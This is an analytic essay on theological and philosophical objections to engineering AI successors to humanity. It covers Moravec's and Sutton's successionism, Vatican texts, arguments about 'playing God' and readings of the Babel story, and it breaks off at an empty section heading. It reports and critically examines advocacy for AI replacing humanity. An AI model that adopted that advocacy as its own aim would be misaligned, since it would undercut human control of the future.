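# Hubris, Babel and Human Limits: Theological Objections to Engineering Our Successors

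## What is being proposed, and what is the objection?

AI succession is the idea that artificial minds more capable than human beings will, or should, take humanity's place in the world. A few roboticists, computer scientists and writers defend it, some as a forecast and some as a goal. Theologians object that the makers are playing God, repeating the offence of the builders of Babel, and refusing limits that are good for human beings. These charges, commonly grouped under the name hubris, are much older than computers. Readers who don't share the theology can still ask whether the charges identify something wrong with making superior beings or only express attachment to the world as it happens to be.

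An artificial successor here means a being, or a population of beings, whose makers intend it to take humanity's place or to carry on what humanity values. "Superior" means more capable than humans, above all in intelligence. A superior being in this sense need not be worth more than a human, just as a chess champion is not worth more than the people he beats.

### The proposal

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that machines would reach human equivalence within forty years. He looked forward to a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted on organism.earth and in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*), but insisted that this would not be oblivion. Genes once carried nearly everything that passed from one generation to the next. Humans came to pass on culture as well, keeping it in nervous systems,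 libraries and computers, and machines do more and more of the work of maintaining it. Moravec argued that once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology, and our DNA "will find itself out of a job".

A few years later, Moravec (1993) estimated in *The Age of Robots* that a computer would need a billion computations per second to match the human retina and, by extrapolation, ten trillion to match a whole brain. Computing power had been growing about a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected powerful enough hardware in less than fifty years and robots that reason like people between 2030 and 2040.

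Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by trial and reward), is the most prominent current advocate of engineering our successors. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole or can decide for everyone how the world should go, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable.

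If the most intelligent beings gain power, humanity loses control of the future but need not die out. Humans hold most of the power on earth now, and other animals still live here, though many species have died out. The argument's four steps also do not show that succession would be good, and Sutton grants that it could go badly. He welcomes it for a different reason. He told Patel that, from the universe's point of view, the great stages so far are stars, planets and life, and designed beings are the next, so "we should be proud". The abstract of his February 2026 lecture *The future of AI* combines the two ideas: if AI is the inevitable next step in the universe's development, people should embrace it with courage and pride. That inference needs further support, because people foresee many inevitable things, including their own deaths, without concluding that they ought to embrace them.

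Patel accepted all four steps of the argument but objected to its tone. Sutton had suggested that people may choose to regard AIs as their offspring. Patel replied that kinship settles little, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand the future to more of them. Sutton answered that how people feel about change depends largely on how good they think the present is, and he thinks it "pretty bad". He also warned against feeling entitled because we were here first, and called it "kind of aggressive" to demand that the future evolve as one wishes. So Sutton, too, appeals to human limits. He thinks the people who overreach are those who want to control the long-term future, and his opponents have to address whether building a successor is a larger attempt at the same thing.

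The question is less remote than it was in 1988. As of October 2026, about two of the forty years that Moravec allowed remain, and the idea has an organised following. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026) reported on an invitation-only symposium, held in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences, on making a "Worthy Successor" that people would want to replace humanity. According to the article, when Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should remain a tool, the organiser, Daniel Faggella, told him that he was in probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The remark suggests how rare support for a successor is. Sutton, however, puts super-intelligent agents several decades away, according to *Experience beats knowledge* in NUS News.

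Successionists also disagree about what kind of successor they want. Faggella describes his interview series as a search for posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future", which implies that some would not deserve it. His episode with the astronomer Martin Rees is titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, and on that condition a brilliant machine with no inner life would have no claim to take our place.

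### Two Vatican documents

Much of the recent theological reply comes from Rome, in two texts that differ in authority. One is the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Catholic Church. Catholics owe it serious assent, although popes do not ordinarily use encyclicals to define doctrine infallibly. Leo signed this one on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour, and the Vatican published it ten days later.

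The International Theological Commission is a panel of theologians whom the pope appoints to study doctrinal questions for the Vatican. Its documents are expert advice, not papal teaching. Its members voted unanimously in 2025 for the text that became *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, and the Commission's president, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, authorised publication on 9 February 2026 after Pope Leo had approved. Neither text binds Protestants, Orthodox Christians, Jews or Muslims, who, like unbelievers, have to judge the arguments on their merits.

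The Commission uses "artificial general intelligence" to mean a technology able to replace every computational and operational aspect of human intelligence, and judges this goal "still far off". Its case does not depend on that judgement, because the Commission raises the same questions about human intelligence whether the technology is distant or imminent.

### Three projects under one name

Critics of "transcending humanity" often have several different undertakings in view, and an objection that works against one may have no force against another.

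Enhancement changes human beings themselves, including their lifespan, their memory and their children's genes. The International Theological Commission describes transhumanism, the movement that promotes enhancement, as the belief that people should use science and technology to overcome biological limits, particularly ageing and even death. Coexistence means making artificial minds, perhaps superior to ours, that exist alongside humans as tools, colleagues or in some less familiar role. Replacement ends humanity and puts successors in its place.

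The advocates themselves blur these lines. Moravec wrote in 1993 that humanity will have "produced a worthy successor, or transcended inherited limitations", depending on one's point of view. Sutton's phrase, quoted above, groups digital intelligence with augmented humans, and his institute, Amii, describes his aim as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" more intelligent beings. But the difference is more than a point of view, because an enhanced person is still there to enjoy or regret the change, whereas after replacement the people who made the successors, or their descendants, are gone. Some successionists deny that this matters, but they need an argument about what is valuable in human survival.

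In *Theology and Technology*, the theologian Noreen Herzfeld quotes the philosopher Michael Sandel, who objects to genetic enhancement because he sees in it a "drive to mastery" that loses sight of human powers as gifts. This objection applies to parents who redesign a child, but it does not obviously apply to engineers who build a machine without altering any child. Anyone who extends it to those engineers must say which gift they have failed to appreciate.

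The Commission calls the desire to surpass oneself an essential part of human nature. It separates a good way of surpassing oneself, open to what lies beyond human nature, from a bad one, which means "the replacement or suppression of the human". It also distinguishes transhumanism from posthumanism, which doubts whether there is a human form worth preserving and treats the boundary between humans and machines as fluid. Posthumanism in this sense removes one reason a person might have for opposing a plan to replace humans, though it is not itself such a plan.

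### Creature, finitude, hubris, pride

In theology, a creature is anything that God made and keeps in existence, including humans, animals and angels. Creatures can still play an active role in creation. The Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner calls humans "created co-creators" because they further God's purposes by what they make, though Herzfeld notes that some find the phrase dangerously close to claiming equality with God. Humans also need not be the most capable creatures, and the psalm that opens the Commission's argument places them a little lower than the angels. Christians therefore already believe in minds greater than their own, so they cannot be objecting merely to the existence of such minds.

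Finitude is the condition of being limited and dependent, and every creature shares it. Mortality is one of these limits, but in Christian tradition a creature can be finite without being mortal. Angels are finite and do not die, and Christians hope for a risen life in which they will still be finite but will no longer die. An argument that limits are good for us therefore does not by itself show that death is good for us.

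The Commission lists limitation, finitude and transience, and then adds "the disorder introduced by sin" as a separate item. Being limited is not a fault, so a technology could push back a limit without affecting sin. This is roughly the position of Nigel Cameron and Amy DeBaets, whom Herzfeld quotes as saying that no genetic manipulation will make people morally perfect. The Commission directs its criticism at how people handle finitude. They can treat it as the whole truth about themselves, flee it into a "fictitious infinity", or try to come to terms with it. The Commission commends a fourth response, which is to live in the tension between finite and infinite and hope for a fulfilment received as a gift.

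Of these terms, hubris has changed meaning the most. In modern English it means excessive ambition. In the second book of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle treats it as a kind of insult, in which one person shames another for the pleasure of feeling superior, with nothing else to gain. By that definition, someone who attempts something enormous without insulting anyone is not guilty of hubris. Greek tragedy comes closer to the modern sense. In Aeschylus's *Persians*, the ghost of King Darius uses the word of the army that his son Xerxes led into Greece, but even there the offence he names is plundering the gods' images and burning their temples. The useful meaning, between these two, is overreach that ignores or insults a limit one ought to respect. Anyone who accuses the builders of artificial successors of hubris should therefore explain whose limit is at issue and why it deserves respect, since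 the size of the undertaking alone does not justify the charge.

Christian writers more often speak of pride, and the classic account is in Book 14 of Augustine's *City of God*. Augustine defines pride as the appetite for a perverse kind of elevation, in which the soul abandons the God it ought to hold to and becomes its own end. He does not think elevation itself is bad. He argues that Adam and Eve could better have become like gods by obediently clinging to God, and that they became less by grasping for more. The Commission similarly contrasts divinisation, the Christian teaching that God gives human beings a share in the divine life, with the dream of "becoming like gods", in which people try to seize a similar elevation for themselves.

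When Sutton says we should be proud of our artificial offspring, he means the satisfaction of a parent, so the remark is not evidence of the vice Augustine described. To show that vice, a critic would need evidence that the builders want to be their own source and end. Sutton's description of humanity as one stage in a longer process suggests, if anything, the opposite.

### What exactly is wrong, on each objection

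An objection to making a successor can find the wrong in any of four places, and it helps to ask what would have to change for the objection to no longer apply.

The objection can be to the act of making itself, whatever the motives or results. Catholic teaching on procreation takes this form. According to Herzfeld, the Church holds that human life should begin only in the sexual union of a married couple, and so rejects in vitro fertilisation even when the parents are loving and the child is healthy.

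The objection may be to the maker's motive. The Commission calls transhumanism's search for technological immortality a presumption "both naive and arrogant". Charges of hubris and pride are usually objections of this kind. They have a weakness as arguments for a ban, because someone else might build the same machine out of compassion or curiosity.

The objection can be to the product. The Commission complains that transhumanist and posthumanist dreams rest on a kind of knowledge "without a body, without limits, without ties, and without moral sense". The complaint is serious if that describes what the engineers make, but it doesn't apply to a machine that has a body, ties and a moral sense.

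The objection can also be to the consequences, such as extinction, inequality or the loss of human control. One example is the Commission's worry that markets and profit will shape enhancement at the expense of people with few opportunities. Most secular arguments against succession are also about consequences, so a theologian who offers only these adds no new reason to oppose it.

Real objections mix these types. Herzfeld gives two reasons for the Catholic prohibition on germline therapy, which edits genes that later generations will inherit. The therapy might introduce lasting harms into the human gene pool, and it requires in vitro fertilisation. Safer techniques would resolve the worry about harm but not the objection to in vitro fertilisation, which concerns the act itself.

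### When an objection is principled

Sutton suspects that resistance to succession is only a preference for things as they are. An objection avoids that suspicion if it meets three conditions.

1. Its ground does not depend on how things now stand. "Humans have always been the cleverest animals on earth, so they should remain so" fails at once, because the only reason it offers is the present arrangement.
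2. It forbids some cases and allows others, and the person making it can say which. A complaint against interfering with nature that would also condemn vaccines has proved too much, unless its author is willing to give up vaccines.
3. It would still hold if the starting point were different. Suppose humans had always lived beside made minds greater than their own. An opponent of such minds should then be prepared to call that world worse or wrong, and to say why. (The reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to detect bias towards the status quo, is a more exact relative of this question.)

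The Catholic position on in vitro fertilisation passes this test. It rests on a claim about marriage and the sexual act, not on custom. It rules out conceiving a healthy child in a laboratory, while the Church permits gene therapy that affects only the patient. It would condemn laboratory conception even in a society where every child had been conceived that way for generations. Passing the test does not make the position true. Other Christian traditions, Herzfeld observes, find it much less clear what counts as natural, and most Protestants are comfortable with contraception, which Paul VI rejected as contrary to natural law.

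## What does the charge of playing God mean?

People accused of playing God are accused of taking a power, a decision or a role that is not for humans to take. Those who make the charge often give no reason for it, unlike the Catholic ban on in vitro fertilisation, which has a stated reason that critics can dispute. Simons (2022), in *Playing God*, quotes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who recognised that people think such acts wrong in themselves, whatever their results, but found it "deeply unclear" what the injunction means.

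### How the phrase reached the laboratory

According to Simons, the phrase seems to have started in medicine, in arguments over who should get scarce treatments. People later used it to object to new technologies.

Paul Ramsey, a Methodist theologian at Princeton, applied the phrase "playing God" to genetics in *Fabricated Man* (1970), a book about cloning and schemes for breeding better human beings. "Men ought not to play God before they learn to be men," he wrote, and once they had learned, he added, they would not. He objected that the geneticists claimed unlimited dominion over human nature, and that cloning would separate procreation from the love of husband and wife. He also argued that Jews and Christians expect God to bring human history to an end and have no duty to prevent this by every means they can devise. An opponent of artificial successors who uses Ramsey's phrase therefore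 cannot also cite him for the view that human extinction is the worst thing that could happen. Ramsey's position does leave room to distinguish between accepting an end that God brings and arranging one ourselves.

Some people accepted the label of playing God. Simons quotes the ethicist Joseph Fletcher, who wrote "Let's play God" in a 1974 book on genetic control, and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who asked in 2003 who would play God if scientists didn't.

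In the summer of 1980, soon after the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on an oil-eating bacterium, the general secretaries of three religious bodies wrote to President Carter about genetic engineering. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gene splicing*, the bodies were the National Council of Churches, the Synagogue Council of America and the US Catholic Conference. The letter warned of "those who would play God", but much of the complaint was that no government body was exercising adequate control over the work or addressing the ethical questions.

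The President's Commission replied officially in *Splicing Life* (1982). The commissioners asked the three bodies what specifically theological concern lay behind the letter. The scholars whom the bodies appointed to answer said that gene splicing raised questions of responsibility, and that biblical religion makes human beings in some sense co-creators with God. They did not accuse the scientists of usurping a power that humans should not have, and so declined to defend the literal meaning of "playing God", a phrase their own leaders had used.

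The commissioners then considered other meanings. They thought some people used the phrase to express awe at how close biologists had come to understanding the machinery of life, which is not an objection. Others meant that scientists were creating new forms of life, but breeders of plants and animals have long done that. A third group meant arrogant interference with nature. The commissioners took this more seriously, though they found no reason to think gene splicing inherently wrong for humans. Later in *Splicing Life*, they valued the phrase as a warning that people are "only human" and will some day suffer if they underestimate their own ignorance.

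In June 1983, church leaders ranging from 22 Catholic bishops to the Baptist preacher Jerry Falwell signed a resolution asking scientists never to try to alter human heredity, according to *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* (Hilts, 1983). They warned that once the process begins, "there is really no logical place to stop". The activist Jeremy Rifkin, who also signed, asked, "Who do we designate to play God?", according to Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering*.

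### One form, five meanings

The arguments share a form, which the philosopher Moti Mizrahi sets out in *How to Play the “Playing God” Card*: we should not, morally speaking, play God; using a certain technology amounts to playing God; therefore we should not use it. Few people dispute the first premise, since the phrase already carries disapproval, so the argument depends on the second. The support that premise needs varies with which of at least five things the speaker means by “playing God.”

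1. Trespass. God has reserved certain powers to himself. Making this thing uses one of them. So nobody may make it.
2. Ignorance. Nobody should use a power that calls for far more knowledge and control than humans have. Making this thing uses such a power. So nobody should make it, at least for now.
3. Usurped authority. Nobody may settle the fate of others without authority from them and without having to answer to them. The makers of this thing would do that. So they may not make it.
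4. Wrong attitude. Nobody should act out of a desire for mastery that forgets what human beings are. The makers act out of that desire. So they should not be doing what they are doing.
5. Broken boundary. A society depends on certain distinctions, such as the one between persons and things, and nobody may rub them out at will. Making this thing would rub one out. So nobody may make it.

### Trespass, and Hume's river

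The philosopher David Hume attacked the trespass argument in "Of Suicide", an essay he withheld from publication during his lifetime. Christians condemned suicide as an encroachment on God's right to decide when a life ends. Hume replied that God governs the world through general laws, and that human powers belong to that government as much as gravity does. If a man disturbs God's order by shortening his life, he also disturbs it when he prolongs his life by turning aside a stone falling on his head. Hume thought it would be no crime to divert the Nile or the Danube, if anyone could, and asked why it should be a crime to divert a few ounces of blood.

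The dilemma applies beyond suicide. If every human change to the course of things is a trespass, so is building a house. If human action is one of the means by which providence works, then nothing humans do is a trespass. Anyone who wants to condemn some changes and allow others needs a further rule to tell them apart.

The President's Commission reached nearly the same point by asking what "interfering with nature" could mean. In one sense a doctor who prescribes spectacles interferes with nature, while in another nobody can, because gene splicing follows the same scientific laws as everything else. The commissioners noted the irony that some religious thinkers would call it hubris even to believe that humans could break those laws, since only God works miracles. The remaining possibility was that gene splicing goes against God's purposes, and the commissioners said that anyone who claims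 this must give a reason. None of the scholars from the three religious bodies claimed that gene splicing as such was unnatural in this sense.

In *Playing God Argument and the Transhumanists' Dream of a Brave New World*, Okorie and Ogunsoto (2025) argue against critics of enhancement that if changing the order of nature is playing God, then so are irrigation, appendix operations and caesarean sections. They add that no religious document specifies where to draw the line.

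That last claim is too strong, because the Catholic teaching on procreation draws one. Hume's dilemma also fails to show that God, as owner of everything, must forbid either everything or nothing. A landlord who owns a whole house may let the tenant repaint the walls but forbid him to sell the building. Hume can still fairly ask how we know what God permits. A clear rule can also be a bad one. Early in the third century, the theologian Tertullian held that dyeing cloth was a sin but weaving it was not. Kirkham (2006), in *'Playing God' and 'Vexing Nature'*, explains that colour was considered an essential property, so dyers altered what God had made, while weavers only rearranged the fibres. Hardly anyone now accepts this rule, though it separates the cases clearly.

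The Catholic rule on procreation does not cover artificial successors, because it governs how human beings come into existence. The Commission noted that Pope John Paul II, who had earlier criticised genetic engineering, later approved of gene splicing that aims to relieve people with chromosomal diseases. A rule that permitted only healing would forbid building a successor, but it would also forbid most of what people do, including building telescopes.

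A believer might do better to start from the idea that God has entrusted the earth to human care. A trustee may use and improve what he holds, but ordinarily he may not hand the trust to somebody else without the consent of the person who appointed him. This rule would forbid replacement but permit coexistence, and it would apply no matter which creature was the cleverest on earth. However, a religious successionist can reply that God might appoint new trustees through human work, as people once thought he appointed kings through human politics. The critic would then have to show that God hasn't done so.

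The trespass argument is weaker without God. Mizrahi quotes the philosopher Gordon Graham, who asks how anyone could usurp God's function if there is no God. Secular versions usually replace God with nature, which turns the charge into what Kirkham calls "vexing nature". Hume's dilemma still applies to these versions, and they have no divine grant of authority to appeal to.

The dilemma also counts against defenders of succession. Sutton welcomes designed beings as the next stage of the universe. But if everything people do is part of the course of nature, a treaty banning such beings would be too, so the course of nature gives no reason to prefer building them to banning them.

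### Two theologians who decline the charge

Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian who has written on the phrase since the 1990s, thinks Christian theology has no place for the argument. In a passage that Simons quotes, Peters says that people who accuse scientists of playing God are treating nature as sacred and accusing scientists of violating it. In biblical religion, though, nature is not sacred. The President's Commission made the same point by contrasting pagan gods, who inhabit nature and so put it off limits, with the God of the Bible, who transcends it. If that is right, the trespass argument rests on a view of nature that Jews and Christians reject.

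Mizrahi partly disagrees. He traces the worry to the Hebrew Bible, where God gives humans dominion over nature, a power they could abuse. His point supports a concern about abuse, but it does not show that any technology is forbidden in itself.

Peters would ask instead whether a technology answers to a transcendent source of goodness and will "enhance our capacity to love". Engineers who build a machine to hold people's attention for profit would probably fail this test, but it is less clear that the test rules out replacing humanity. Suppose our successors loved one another, and whatever else there was to love, better than humans ever had. Replacement would still fail if "our" means human beings, because no human capacities would be left to enhance. It might pass if the aim is more and better love in the world. Anyone who adopts Peters's question in place of the charge of playing God therefore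 still has to decide whether it matters that humans are the ones who love.

Allen Verhey, a Protestant ethicist, kept the phrase but reversed its use, proposing that if people are going to play God, they should do it as God does. In the Christian story God heals the sick and takes the side of the poor, so people who imitate him will welcome genetic knowledge that serves healing and will want to know whether the poor can get the treatment. Verhey rejected the idea that playing God means entering areas where people have so far been ignorant or powerless, because it limits God's rule to the gaps in human knowledge, which shrink with every discovery. The National Council of Churches (1986), one of the bodies behind the 1980 letter, later wrote in a similar spirit, listing human care of creation among the theological affirmations in its statement on genetics.

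Verhey was writing about medicine, but his proposal also applies to engineering our successors. The God of the Bible makes creatures other than himself, gives them room to act and does not abandon them. Makers who took that as their model would owe continuing care to the minds they made, including minds that suffered or went wrong, and to the humans already here. The duty to existing humans rules out replacement by force or neglect. It is a weaker objection to replacement that happens because people stop having children, unless imitating God's care includes wanting there to be more people.

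Verhey's reading gives believers a richer guide than a prohibition would. But it depends on a particular account of what God is like, and an unbeliever who likes his conclusions will find it simpler to talk about care without mentioning God.

### Acting without the knowledge

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady distinguishes religious from secular versions of the charge. The secular version, as Simons quotes it, is that human beings lack the attributes God would have if there were a God, and go wrong by acting as if they had them. Weckert (2016), in *Playing God*, makes this more specific. New technologies extend human control faster than they extend human competence, so people end up making decisions they don't know how to make well.

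Mizrahi turns the idea into a procedure. Tradition describes God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. For each attribute he poses a critical question about a given technology:

1. Could it get out of the control of human beings, who are not omnipotent?
2. Could it have consequences that human beings, who are not omniscient, fail to foresee?
3. Could human beings, who are not perfectly good, misuse or abuse it?

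The more often the answer is yes, the stronger the argument for holding off until people better understand how things could go wrong. Further evidence can overturn this conclusion. The answers also show where effort is needed. If the only yes is to the question about misuse, the technology needs laws more than safety engineering. Mizrahi's main example is lethal autonomous weapons, which could "go rogue" or fall into the wrong hands. He thinks the argument covers AI in general, even though its makers don't intervene directly in nature, because his version concerns human limits rather than nature.

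It is too easy to answer yes to these questions. A dam can burst or unexpectedly ruin a delta, and one country can use it as a weapon against a neighbour downstream. By this test, the engineer who diverts Hume's river is playing God. Alexandre Erler points out in the Uehiro Centre's *Is "playing God" just a meaningless phrase?* that everything we do might have unforeseen consequences, so a critic should at least suggest what they might be. To be useful, the questions must cover how likely and how large the harm is, and whether anyone could undo it.

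Mizrahi is also too quick to infer pretence from risk. He says that people who use a technology that could escape their control are pretending that it couldn't. But a surgeon who warns a patient that an operation may fail, and then performs it, is not pretending that success is certain.

Mizrahi quotes Weckert conceding that, from a secular point of view, the talk of God is redundant if the argument comes down to risk. Mizrahi disagrees. He says an argument from bad consequences rests on a causal claim and yields practical advice, while his own rests on a comparison between humans and the concept of God and yields a moral conclusion. The difference is hard to see in practice, because all three of his questions are about what might happen. Weckert's concession seems to me only partly right, since the comparison reminds people which kinds of limit to check.

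The ignorance argument is stronger for an artificial successor than for most technologies. Anyone who could predict every move of a better chess player would play as well as that player, so the makers of a superior mind cannot expect to foresee in detail what it will do. They can still hope to know its aims, as a spectator knows that the champion is trying to win, but they would need to know more than that before letting it take over. Some successionists hold that humans should step aside only for conscious machines, and there is no agreed test for machine consciousness. Doctors can monitor patients taking a new drug and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but replacing humans would remove the people who would notice and correct a mistake.

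This version of the objection doesn't depend on God, and it justifies only delay, because it would lapse if the makers learned enough. It also applies to people who refuse to build. Mizrahi asks in a footnote whether leaving a technology unused could count as playing God, but sets the question aside because people commonly use the phrase for acts, not omissions. Sutton would not set it aside, because he thinks opponents of succession are the ones who overreach. To answer him, a critic has to argue that waiting keeps more choices open than building does. That is plausible where the alternative is replacement, because people who wait can still build later but can't reverse the decision once machines have replaced them.

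### Who gave them the right?

Rifkin's question about whom we designate to play God is about legitimate authority rather than knowledge, since a wise and well-informed ruler may still have no right to rule. Kirkham notes that people often use the phrase for life-and-death decisions by those in power, when the people affected find the decisions authoritarian. The 1980 letter's complaint about missing oversight is also about authority.

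One of Sutton's own claims supports this argument. If, as he says, no one speaks for humanity as a whole, then no one can consent to succession or refuse it on humanity's behalf. A laboratory that built a successor would be making the decision for everybody, with less claim to represent them than any parliament has. Sutton can answer that nobody will have decided anything, because succession will come about through many separate acts of research. That may be true of research in general, but a group that sets out to make beings that will replace humanity has made a decision.

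If a fair worldwide vote could supply the missing authority, the objection is to the procedure, and it condemns only a succession that goes ahead without such a vote. If no vote could supply it, the critic needs to explain why. One secular reason is that a majority has no right to dispose of a minority's lives. This rules out any replacement that kills people who refuse it, but not one that comes about because people freely choose not to have children. A believer can go further and say that humanity does not own its future and so cannot vote it away. This turns the authority argument back into the trespass argument, which needs an account of the limits God has set on what humans may do with their future.

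The objection also concerns the successors themselves. Simons cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who feared that genetically designed people might no longer see themselves as the sole authors of their own lives, or as the equals of those who came before. Erler finds a related worry in Coady, that parents who select a child's traits would narrow the lives open to that child. The makers of an artificial mind would choose far more about it than any parent could about a child. The complaint fits coexistence better than replacement, since successors who outlived their designers would have no one left to be unequal to, though they would still have the aims their designers gave them.

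### What sort of person would want to?

Kirkham thinks the readings so far miss what troubles people. In her view the charge is about character, about what sort of person would want to do such a thing. She rejects the bioethicist Ruth Chadwick's reading of the charge as mainly a warning about unpredictable results. Kirkham points out that people have still played God even if everything turns out well. Chadwick recalls that the Greek gods punished hubris terribly, and Kirkham answers that they punished it because it was already a vice. In the same way, stealing a pie is bad because it is greedy, whether or not the thief gets caught.

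Kirkham's best illustration comes from *The Winter's Tale*. Perdita won't grow streaked carnations because human art helped make them. Polixenes replies that the art which changes nature is itself nature's work, roughly the point Hume made about a century and a half later. Perdita agrees with him but still refuses to plant them. Kirkham reads Perdita as disliking showy things made for the wrong purposes, so an argument about what counts as natural doesn't answer her objection.

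Simons finds this artificial, because people who call a technology unnatural seem to be talking about the technology and not about the inventor's character. Coady worries that the charge will end up applying to any kind of wrongdoing. Erler observes that hubristic people may do things that benefit humanity, in which case we should let them. An anonymous reviewer raised the further difficulty that calling someone's ambition hubris presupposes a limit which the person has overstepped. Kirkham replies in a note that the charge of hubris makes sense inside and outside religion, and that people can define their own limits. But people can also redefine those limits, and a successionist may propose to do so.

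The force of this version of the objection depends on who is building the successor. It counts against a founder who wants to be remembered as the father of a new species, but hardly at all against someone who thinks, as Sutton seems to, that human beings are one passing stage and should not cling to their position. Someone can make the objection without believing in God, but they need some account of what human beings are for, such as the one Kirkham takes from Aristotle. The dispute over succession is largely about that question.

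### A boundary that people live by

In the most unusual reading, Simons argues that every society must answer some questions that further knowledge cannot settle. Doctors find no sharp line in nature between a living body and a dead one, but a family has to know when to hold the funeral. Similarly, some people in comas lack the capacities that philosophers propose as marks of personhood, but societies still have to decide who is a person with rights and who is a thing. The answers are conventions, and a convention that everyone recognises as one is open to endless challenge. Societies therefore present these distinctions as coming from beyond human choice, usually through religion. On this account, people play God when they take over religion's task by crossing or redrawing such a line, without being able to give the new line the same authority.

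When the geneticist Craig Venter's institute sought a patent on a synthetic microbe in 2007, the campaigning organisation ETC Group said he had "breached a societal boundary". An artificial successor would disturb much more than a synthetic microbe does. People use the line between persons and things to decide whom or what they may own, switch off, mourn or leave their property to, and a machine with a serious claim to inherit the earth does not fit on either side of that line.

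Simons's version of the charge needs no religious belief, because it does not assume that God exists or that nature has sharp boundaries. But this also weakens it as an objection. By his own account, the distinctions are products of history that differ between cultures and change over time. A society that had always counted some machines as persons would have no boundary here to break, so this version of the charge is not a principled objection to making such minds. Simons does not claim that the arguments are decisive, only that critics who refute them by pointing out that nature contains no such line have missed why people care about it.

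He also thinks that people rarely give up such distinctions because of an argument, and that they change more as converts do, through stories and examples that make a new way of drawing the line seem livable. He advises supporters of a technology to offer such stories. Advocates of succession already tell them. By calling the machines progeny or offspring, Moravec and Sutton treat them as family rather than things, and parents expect and hope that their children will outlive them.

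## What does the Tower of Babel story condemn?

In the first nine verses of Genesis 11, people who share one language begin building a city and a tower, and God confuses their speech and scatters them over the earth. The narrator never explains what they did wrong. The rabbis of the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and lore, noticed this and asked what the sin was, in a passage given in *Tower of Bavel* on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. Many readers treat the builders as the standard example of human arrogance, and Pope Leo XIV used them in 2026 as his picture of the wrong way to develop AI. Anyone who cites Babel against artificial successors is therefore relying on one of several different interpretations of the sin.

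### The nine verses

When the story opens, the whole earth has "one language and the same words". This is odd, because Genesis 10 has just listed the peoples descended from Noah, each in its own territory. An essay on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, suggests that whoever arranged the chapters may have put them out of order for a reason.

In verse 2 the people settle on a plain in Shinar, in southern Mesopotamia. In verse 3 they fire bricks and use bitumen for mortar. The narrator remarks that they had brick instead of stone, as if explaining a foreign method to readers who built in stone, but does not judge the method.

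In verse 4, the builders say they want a city, a tower "with its top in the heavens" and a name for themselves, because otherwise they will be scattered. Their motives are reputation and fear. The Hebrew word for the tower usually means a watchtower or a fortification, but Walton (1995), in *The Mesopotamian Background of the Tower of Babel Account and Its Implications*, takes the building to be a ziggurat, the stepped temple tower of Mesopotamian cities, for which Hebrew had no word.

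In verse 5 God has to come down even to see the tower, so its height can hardly be what troubles him. In verse 6 he says that this is only the beginning, and that "nothing that they propose to do will now be impossible for them". This sounds close to modern worries about runaway technology, but God connects the builders' power with their being one people with one language. He does not mention the bricks or the tower, and he does not call the builders wicked.

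The builders twice say "Come, let us", and in verse 7 God repeats the phrase and confuses their language. In verse 8 he scatters them, which is what they feared, and they stop building the city. Nobody dies, and the narrator does not report that the tower fell. Verse 9 explains the city's name, Babel, by a pun on *balal*, the Hebrew verb for confusing. Babel is also the Bible's ordinary name for Babylon, whose army destroyed Jerusalem early in the sixth century BCE.

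### Pride against heaven

The most common answer is that the builders were rebelling against God. This reading goes back at least to *Jubilees*, a Jewish retelling of Genesis from around 200 BCE, in which they build the tower to climb into heaven. In 3 Baruch, another early Jewish work, they want to pierce heaven.

In the first century CE, the Jewish historian Josephus, in *The Antiquities of the Jews*, gave the builders a leader and a plan. God had told Noah's descendants to send out colonies so they would not quarrel and could farm more of the earth. They refused. They credited their prosperity to their own power and suspected that God wanted them divided so they would be easier to oppress. Nimrod, Noah's great-grandson, encouraged their defiance and gradually turned his government into a tyranny. He promised revenge on God for drowning their forefathers and a tower too high for any flood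 to reach, which the builders waterproofed with bitumen.

More than three centuries later, Augustine's *City of God* also made Nimrod the founder. Augustine argued that no tower, however high, could hurt God, so the fault lay in the builders' intention, an "impious pride", which he contrasted with the humility that lifts the heart towards God. He also thought the punishment fitted the offence. Rulers give orders with the tongue, so a man who would not understand God's commands lost the power to make others understand his own.

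Much of this comes from outside the nine verses. Nimrod appears in Genesis 10, where Babel is the beginning of his kingdom, but he is not named in the story of the tower. Augustine called him a hunter "against the Lord", though he knew that the Greek word he was translating could also mean "before", and modern translators usually render the Hebrew as "before". According to the Talmud, one school of rabbis held that the builders meant to strike heaven with axes until its waters flowed, but the rabbis in the Land of Israel laughed at this and asked why the builders would then have chosen a valley instead of a mountain.

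The best evidence of pride in the nine verses is the builders' wish to make a name for themselves. The OUPblog essay points out that in the next chapter God promises to make Abram's name great, which may mean that a name should be received rather than seized. But King David later makes a name for himself, and God does not object. The builders' other motive, fear of being scattered, is nearly the opposite of hubris.

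Applied to artificial successors, the pride reading is an objection to the makers' motives, and it has the same weakness as other such objections when used to justify a ban. Josephus adds a more specific objection, because his builders want the tower as insurance against another flood. God has already promised in Genesis 9 never to flood the earth again, so they are distrusting his promise. Moravec hoped that machines would carry human culture on without human biology, and a person might want a successor as insurance, so that something of value would survive if humanity did not. Believers who think that God has promised humanity a future could object to such a successor on the same grounds, but they would have to explain why the objection does not extend to flood defences. Noah's ark was also insurance, although he built it on God's instructions.

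### Refusing to spread out

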